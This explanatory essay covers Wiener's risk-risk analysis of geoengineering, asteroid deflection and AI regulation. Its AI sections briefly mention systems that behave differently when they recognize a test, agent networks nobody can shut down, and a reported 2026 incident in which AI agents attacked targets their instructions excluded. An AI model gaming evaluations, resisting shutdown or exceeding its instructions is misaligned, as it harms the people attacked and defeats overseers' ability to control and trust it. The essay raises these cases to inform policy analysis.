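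None of these options is clearly risk-superior. The comparison mostly carries out the "confront" step, because Wiener and colleagues list the risks without trying to quantify each one. It still shows differences that someone considering only temperature might miss, such as those between a sunshade and sulfates.

The main climate treaties barely address SRM, while separate agreements cover ozone, acid deposition and hostile changes to the environment. Wiener and colleagues consider three ways to govern SRM: separate institutions acting independently, separate institutions that coordinate, and a single comprehensive regulator. A single regulator could weigh all the risks together, but it would take years to create and would concentrate power, and its mistakes would affect everyone. Wiener and colleagues would start by coordinating existing bodies, although they admit it is hard to name a suitable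 coordinator.

The legal gap may also be smaller than they suggest. Alemanno and Sugiyama (2026), in *Regulating the Unthinkable*, report research finding that existing international bodies cover many of the possible harms. However, these bodies are better placed to restrict SRM than to decide when anyone should use it.

Wiener and colleagues make two proposals that they think both supporters and opponents of SRM could accept. The first is a series of international assessments of the physical and political risks of several techniques under different scenarios. The second is an international system to monitor preparations as well as deployments. It could reduce the danger of surprise, help enforce a moratorium and help establish whether SRM had caused a later drought or flood.

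Recent experience supports the case for monitoring. In late 2022, the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulfur dioxide from Mexico without the government's knowledge, and Mexico responded with a ban on such experiments. A monitoring system might miss a few balloons, but a deployment large enough to cool the planet would be harder to hide. Agreement on the assessments looks less likely. Supporters of a proposed international agreement against using SRM want to keep SRM out of intergovernmental climate assessments because they fear that studying it as a policy option will normalize it.

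### Asteroid defence

Wiener also applied the method to asteroids in a 2025 article with Chase Hamilton. Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it, deliberately or by mistake. Suppose the natural chance of a catastrophic impact were 1 in 100 million a year. If deflection technology prevented every natural impact but added a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of a human-caused one, the total risk would be ten times larger.

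Even a well-meant attempt to deflect an asteroid can move risk from one population to another. A slow push shifts the predicted impact point across the Earth's surface before the asteroid misses the planet, so people who were safe are in danger for a time. Restricting the technology would leave everyone more exposed to natural impacts. Wiener and Hamilton would have cooperative institutions review missions that move asteroids and regulate the equipment.

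Better detection comes closer to a risk-superior move. If astronomers find a dangerous asteroid decades in advance, governments can wait to build a deflector until they need one. The same telescopes could also reveal that someone had changed an asteroid's course. Better detection would not help much against an object that astronomers discovered late.

### How common are the trade-offs?

Opponents of regulation have often cited countervailing risks to argue against precaution. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, examined many of the cases these arguments rely on, from airbags and mercury in fish to pesticides, drinking water and saccharin. They concluded that only a small number were real risk-risk trade-offs. In some cases the countervailing risk never appeared. In many others there were safer alternatives, which regulators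 could have found through better assessment or by consulting more of the people affected.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a trade-off. Some California mechanics developed nerve damage after makers of brake cleaners replaced chlorinated solvents with n-hexane, partly in response to environmental rules. Water-based brake washers could have avoided both dangers. By Wiener's definition this is a trade-off, because reducing one risk increased another. Someone who counts only unavoidable conflicts would call it a bad choice of substitute.

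Graham and Wiener (2008) replied in a comment. Hansen and Tickner (2008) responded in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*, and Graham and Wiener added a rejoinder, *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs*. The two sides are closer on policy than the exchange suggests, because both positions lead to a search for safer alternatives. Hansen and colleagues think that sound decisions should always consider reasonable trade-offs. Wiener and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a countervailing risk is not necessarily a reason to leave the original risk alone, and that even a large one may only mean that the government should choose a better policy.

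They differ more on which mistake to worry about. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner note that governments ignored a warning in most of the cases in the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports. Reports with that title would naturally include mostly late responses, so the proportion does not show how common overreaction is.

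The frequency of past trade-offs matters less for uncommons risks than for brake cleaners, where doctors noticed the mechanics' symptoms and manufacturers could change the product. If the countervailing risk is itself a global catastrophe, there may be no chance to correct the choice, so a government has reason to look for such risks even if they are rare.

### McLaren's objections

In *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* (2025), Duncan McLaren criticizes the use of risk–risk analysis on SRM because he thinks it is likely to encourage excessive reliance on SRM. His main target is a 2022 report by Felgenhauer, Wiener and others, which devoted about ten pages to the physical risks and three to the political ones. McLaren, who supports the proposed agreement against using SRM, argues that the report assumed good governance of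 SRM while comparing it with a world in which climate change is governed badly. He also objects that the report included no scenario in which SRM did more harm than good.

He also thinks the framing presents a false choice. If SRM is compared only with dangerous warming, it can look like the lesser evil, and more radical cuts in fossil fuel use are left out.

Wiener and colleagues answer some of this in their 2025 article. They include emissions cuts and adaptation in the comparison, and they say that analysts could also compare SRM with more ambitious cuts than governments now plan. SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight, likewise treats comparing warming with and without SRM as a simple version of the analysis, and considering a full portfolio of climate policies as a more thorough one, in its guide *Risk-risk analysis*. McLaren also wants broad public participation. Wiener and colleagues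 reply that officials need to know whom each option would affect before they can decide whose voices to include, and that the method helps them find out.

McLaren's point about interaction is harder to answer. In the table above, the chance of A stays at 10 in 10,000 until the government adopts a policy. This is realistic for asteroids, because planning a deflection does not make an impact more likely. It may not be for climate risk, because merely discussing SRM could lead governments to cut emissions less. Wiener and colleagues list this effect but describe the evidence as mixed, with many studies finding no effect or an increase in efforts to cut emissions. If analysts can't tell which way the effect goes, they can't be sure what risk they are comparing SRM with.

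### When nobody knows the probabilities

McLaren also complains that advocates cite existential danger to justify considering SRM but then assess it with methods designed for everyday risks such as road accidents. An analyst who can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe can't fill in the table, and may give the most weight to whatever is easiest to measure.

A break-even calculation can help. Harding's figures imply that SRM would save about 374,000 lives a year on net. Suppose that a failure of SRM, followed by rapid warming and war, would kill a billion people. SRM would lose its advantage if it raised the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 1 in 2,700. Nobody knows whether it would, and SRM might also make other catastrophes less likely by limiting warming. But experts may be able to judge whether a probability is above or below a threshold even when they cannot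 estimate it exactly. If their plausible estimates fall well on both sides of the threshold, the calculation can show where they disagree but cannot settle who is right.

Some of the difficulty with infinite losses also disappears when the dangers on both sides are equally bad. If each would end human life, the analyst does not have to put a price on extinction, because the option with the lower total probability of extinction is better at any price.

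Decision rules that avoid probabilities also have problems. McLaren mentions one that ranks options by their worst outcomes, and notes that it would rule out SRM because of termination shock. But if unchecked warming could also be existential, both choices have a catastrophic worst case and the rule gives no clear answer. The precautionary principle has a similar limit. Alemanno and Sugiyama summarize work on European Union law which concludes that the principle can inform the decision whether to use SRM, but cannot determine which choice is right.

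Risk-superior moves require less information because an analyst needs to know only that an option lowers each risk, not by how much. But this holds only for the risks the analyst considers, and deciding when to stop adding risks again depends on probabilities. An analyst who assigns a remote side effect zero probability will never study it, but if they assign it a tiny chance of causing an infinite loss, the analysis will never end.

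## Use by existential-risk researchers and application to AI

Wiener presented his argument to existential-risk researchers at a colloquium on catastrophic and existential risk in Los Angeles in March 2017, and in a public lecture that July at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. The lecture covered both halves of his 2016 article, which explain why rare catastrophic risks are neglected and argue for careful precaution. Wiener also lists himself as a past member of CSER's advisory board.

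People who cite the article may use only its diagnosis or only its remedies. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, recommended it in passing while explaining why he would never expect governments to respond to catastrophic risks as strongly as he thinks they should. He was citing the diagnosis, but his own advice on remedies is close to Wiener's institutional proposals. Baum sees some opportunity in persuading governments to care more about the risks, but a lot in improving their capacity for skilled work on them.

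Other research also bears on Wiener's diagnosis. In 2022, Matthew Rendall drew on studies of risk perception to argue that psychological biases lead people to give too little attention to the threat of nuclear war. The same year, Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams published interviews with officials and others who work on the governance of emerging technologies, in which scepticism about global catastrophic risk was a main theme. If officials are sceptical too, the gap Wiener describes between experts and the public may instead be between a small group of risk specialists and everyone else.

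In 2020, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divided defences against human extinction into prevention, response and resilience, which aim respectively to stop a catastrophe from starting, spreading across the world and killing everyone. If each step has a 1-in-10 chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, and halving any of the three chances halves the total. The scheme fits well with Wiener's remedies, which are procedures for choosing a precaution, because an agency could use them to decide which of the three defences to strengthen. It also shows where experience can help, because a disaster that starts and then stops provides evidence about the first two steps.

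### From climate policy to AI

By 2022, economists were discussing AI among rare catastrophic risks. That year, Ilan Noy and Tomáš Uher reviewed it alongside solar flares, super-volcanoes and pandemics.

Wiener helped organize a 2018 conference at Duke on the use of AI by government agencies, and in 2021 he spoke on "Framing AI Risk" at a workshop for the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. In March 2024 he gave two talks on what AI regulators could learn from climate policy. He gave the second with Arden Rowell, a law professor at the University of Illinois. It covered existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The talk led to their article *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025), which Duke lists as accepted for publication.

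Wiener helped negotiate the 1992 UN climate convention as a Justice Department lawyer, so climate policy is a natural place for him to look for lessons for AI. The risks of climate change and AI both cross borders and come from activities that people value. In both cases, a company that obeys strict rules at home, such as a steelmaker or an AI developer, can lose business to a foreign rival that doesn't.

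The comparison with climate change is weaker on the point that matters most to Wiener, the chance to learn from mistakes. Greenhouse gases build up over decades and scientists can measure them, so governments have had time to try one climate agreement, see its faults and negotiate another. If people lost control of an AGI, they might get no second attempt. In Wiener's terms, gradual warming is largely a commons problem, while an AGI catastrophe would be an uncommons one. Lessons from climate policy should therefore transfer best where they do not depend on surviving a mistake, such as how to monitor an activity across borders or deal with companies that evade the rules.

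The diagnosis of neglect also fits AI imperfectly. In September 2026, *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and other heads of AI companies were calling for regulation of their own industry. Few people can be unaware of a danger that the companies themselves publicize. But awareness doesn't remove underdeterrence. An executive who believes the danger is real may still go ahead because rivals will, and one would expect someone in that position to ask for regulation.

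Honigsbaum also puts experts' estimates of the chance that AI exterminates humanity at 1% to 50%. In a world of eight billion people, even 1% would mean about 80 million expected deaths. Unless the true figure is far below this range, the disagreement therefore matters more for how much cost a government should accept than for whether it should act.

### The 2026 paper

Rowell and Wiener's most recent work on AI is a September 2026 working paper. In February, Wiener had listed it under a title that referred to "strategic actors" and ended "from Climate to AGI". The final title instead uses "reactions" and "AI", and the latter covers more than the most advanced systems. The paper is part of a series on emerging technologies that the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Next Frontier* presented at a forum in Washington on 25 September, along with papers on AI in agriculture and on regulatory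 sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules).

In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), Rowell and Wiener start by treating a technology as a bundle of opportunities and risks, and regulation as another bundle, because it reduces some risks and creates others. A regulator with complete information could compare the bundles, but nobody has complete information while a technology is still emerging, and the law usually lags behind the technology.

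Rowell and Wiener then identify four features that many emerging technologies share, and recommend responses to them:

| Feature | Response |
|---|---|
| Little information at first | Adaptive regulation, including reviews of how a rule has worked |
| Repeated change over time | Adaptive regulation, including periodic review and successive updates |
| Possible extreme risks or opportunities | Specify the extremes, then plan for them, for example with scenarios |
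| Reactions to regulation | Combine prevention with preparations to cope |

Wiener usually bases the case for adaptive regulation on the first two, as in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, a 2017 talk by Bennear and Wiener. The 2026 paper lists extreme outcomes and reactions alongside them as separate problems.

Regulators need time to collect information about a new technology, but the technology can change before they finish. A year of records would help a regulator estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but by then the developer may have replaced the model, and the records would describe a product that nobody uses. If developers release a new generation every six months, a review every five years would come once in ten generations.

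One option is to revise rules in response to events as well as on a fixed schedule. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* proposes a system of this kind, with modular rules, real-time monitoring and several different triggers for action. It argues that the European Union's present system can detect problems but cannot respond to them.

Frequent revision also gives lobbyists more opportunities. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes a dispute over proposals to revise the EU's AI Act, in which critics warned that changing it under American pressure could expose Europeans to serious risks. A revision is adaptive in Rowell and Wiener's sense only if regulators make it because they have learned something, so weakening a rule because a trading partner objects does not qualify.

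Revising a policy requires evidence. If officials demand strong proof of harm before they regulate at all, they may postpone the testing and reporting requirements that would produce that evidence. This is a good reason to begin with those requirements, which also cost less than restrictions and are easier to reverse.

### Extreme risks without trial and error

In his 2020 essay, Wiener warned that learning by adaptation may itself be a risky strategy for existential risks. In 2026, he and Rowell recommended adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. The two positions are compatible because a default allows exceptions, and Rowell and Wiener treat extreme risks separately.

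Their first step is to specify the extreme outcome. "AI catastrophe" is too vague to plan for. A pathogen designed with AI's help and a network of AI agents that nobody can shut down would both be AI catastrophes, but screening synthetic DNA orders would help only with the pathogen.

The next step is to explore strategies, and Rowell and Wiener give scenario planning as an example. Officials might work through an imagined sequence of events, noting who would have authority at each stage and what they would need to know. Rowell and Wiener want to make an extreme outcome easier to imagine before it happens. This is a direct remedy for the unavailability heuristic, since an invented case serves in place of a remembered one.

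A scenario doesn't show how likely its outcome is, and added detail can mislead people because it makes the scenario more vivid but less probable. If a scenario has five steps, each with an even chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a probability of about 3%. Officials who have just spent a day on the scenario may find that hard to believe. They can reduce this problem by running several very different scenarios and choosing measures that would help in most of them.

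Rowell and Wiener apply the same approach to extreme opportunities. Delaying an AI system that could cure most cancers would lead to more deaths, so a precaution against a remote disaster can also do great harm. But people could still have the cure after a ten-year delay, although too late for those who had died in the meantime, whereas extinction would rule it out permanently.

Deciding which systems need the exception is difficult because a regulator has to do it before release, and the same model might pose both ordinary and extreme risks. Suppose 1 new system in 100 could cause a catastrophe, and the regulator's tests miss 1 in 10 of these. Then 1 new system in 1,000 would wrongly come under the default rules. With 50 releases a year, the chance of at least one such error would be about 5% a year. Not every misclassified system would cause a catastrophe, but the regulator would be relying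 on trial and error for a risk where it could not try again after a catastrophe. The accuracy of the tests therefore limits how safe adaptive regulation can be.

### When companies and AI systems react

Rowell and Wiener call a risk "reactive" when a technology or its operators respond to regulation, for example by circumventing it or stirring up a backlash. Climate policy is a partial model, because power companies react to a carbon tax but carbon dioxide does not. With AI, the technology may react too, since a system that can recognize a test might behave differently during it.

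Strict AI rules can increase the total risk if enough developers move abroad to avoid them, and a regulator who assumed full compliance would miss this. Suppose AI development carries a 10-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, which strict rules would cut to 2 in 10,000 if every developer stayed and obeyed them. Developers who moved to a country without rules would work less carefully than before, so if all of them moved, the risk would rise to 20 in 10,000. If a quarter of the work moved, the total risk would be 6.5 in 10,000, and if half moved, it would be 11. The rules would increase the risk if more than about 44% of the work moved.

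For reactive risks, Rowell and Wiener recommend mitigation together with adaptation. The terms come from climate policy, where mitigation means reducing emissions and adaptation means living with the warming that occurs anyway. For AI, mitigation might include limits on dangerous systems, and adaptation might include making hospitals and power grids harder to hack. Better-protected hospitals are safer whoever attacks them, so adaptation still works when some developers escape the rules by moving abroad or breaking the law.

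*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a parallel case for this half of the strategy. It cites the decline in pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom, which came partly from deliberate planning, through speed limits and safety campaigns, and not only from people learning to be careful. But road safety improved after many people had died, whereas preparations for an uncommons risk have to be made before the catastrophe.

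Adaptation is also limited because nobody can adapt to extinction after it has happened. It can help only by stopping a smaller disaster from growing, which corresponds to the second and third defences that Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues describe. It may also tempt governments to do less to prevent disasters, much as critics fear that solar geoengineering would tempt them to do less to cut emissions.

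### Two parallel proposals

Other scholars have reached similar positions. The Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025) summarizes an article by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Colton Crum, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Notre Dame. Coglianese and Crum think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed "guardrails". They prefer "leashes", or management-based regulation, which would require each firm to set up its own internal system for anticipating and reducing the harms its AI tools might cause.

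Leashes are a form of adaptive regulation that leaves most of the adapting to the firm, which knows its product best. Coglianese and Crum's examples of harms are autonomous vehicle collisions, suicides associated with social media, and bias. All three recur, so firms can learn from them and regulators can see whether a firm's system works. The case for leashes is weaker with an uncommons risk, because the threat of liability gives a firm too little reason to plan well for one. A regulator could partly address this by naming the extreme outcomes that every plan must cover, much as Rowell and Wiener recommend. It would also need staff who could recognize a poor plan.

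In *Radical Optionality*, published by LawAI, Winter and Bullock are mainly concerned with government capacity. They want governments to prepare now for "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society on a very large scale, without yet committing to a particular policy. They argue that what such systems will do is deeply uncertain, but that governments will inevitably have to oversee them. Because the necessary institutions take years to build, Winter and Bullock conclude that society can't wait until the systems exist.

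Wiener's strongest argument for acting early is that people can't learn from a first catastrophe, while Winter and Bullock's is that government is slow. Winter and Bullock's argument would hold even if the first catastrophe were survivable. If a competent agency takes five years to build and clear signs of danger appear two years before the danger itself, a government that waits for the signs will be three years late.

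*Radical Optionality* proposes strong regulatory institutions, flexible legal powers and access to the information officials would need. Winter and Bullock contrast these measures with the precautionary principle because they expect taxpayers to bear the cost and the burden on companies to be negligible. That seems right for hiring experts, but companies would have to do some work to supply the information. Flexible powers also carry a countervailing risk, since a government could use them for purposes other than safety.

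The larger difficulty with Winter and Bullock's approach is that readiness doesn't prevent anything until someone decides to act. A prepared government can respond quickly if it has warning of the danger, but without warning it needs a precaution already in place, and their approach leaves that decision for later. Their proposal therefore works best as a supplement to Wiener's anticipatory precaution, and its value depends on how much warning there is of dangers from AI.

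Some of that warning might come from the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, if these count as near misses. In the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that their instructions had ruled out, according to Honigsbaum, who thinks it may be a sign of much worse to come. Because the attacks happened, the incident was an actual security breach. It was a near miss for a larger disaster only if the same failure in a more capable system could do far more damage, which is plausible but can't be established from this incident. Regulators can still learn from it that instructions are not a reliable safeguard. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has investigated the case. To estimate how often such failures occur, regulators would need to know how many similar runs went well, and companies would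 have to keep disclosing those that didn't. Later models may fail in different ways, so the estimate could soon be out of date. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) describes a forum where scholars discussed the attack's implications for how government should respond. The incident gives policymakers a memorable example, but it may lead them to prepare for more hacking and neglect dangers that have not yet produced an incident.
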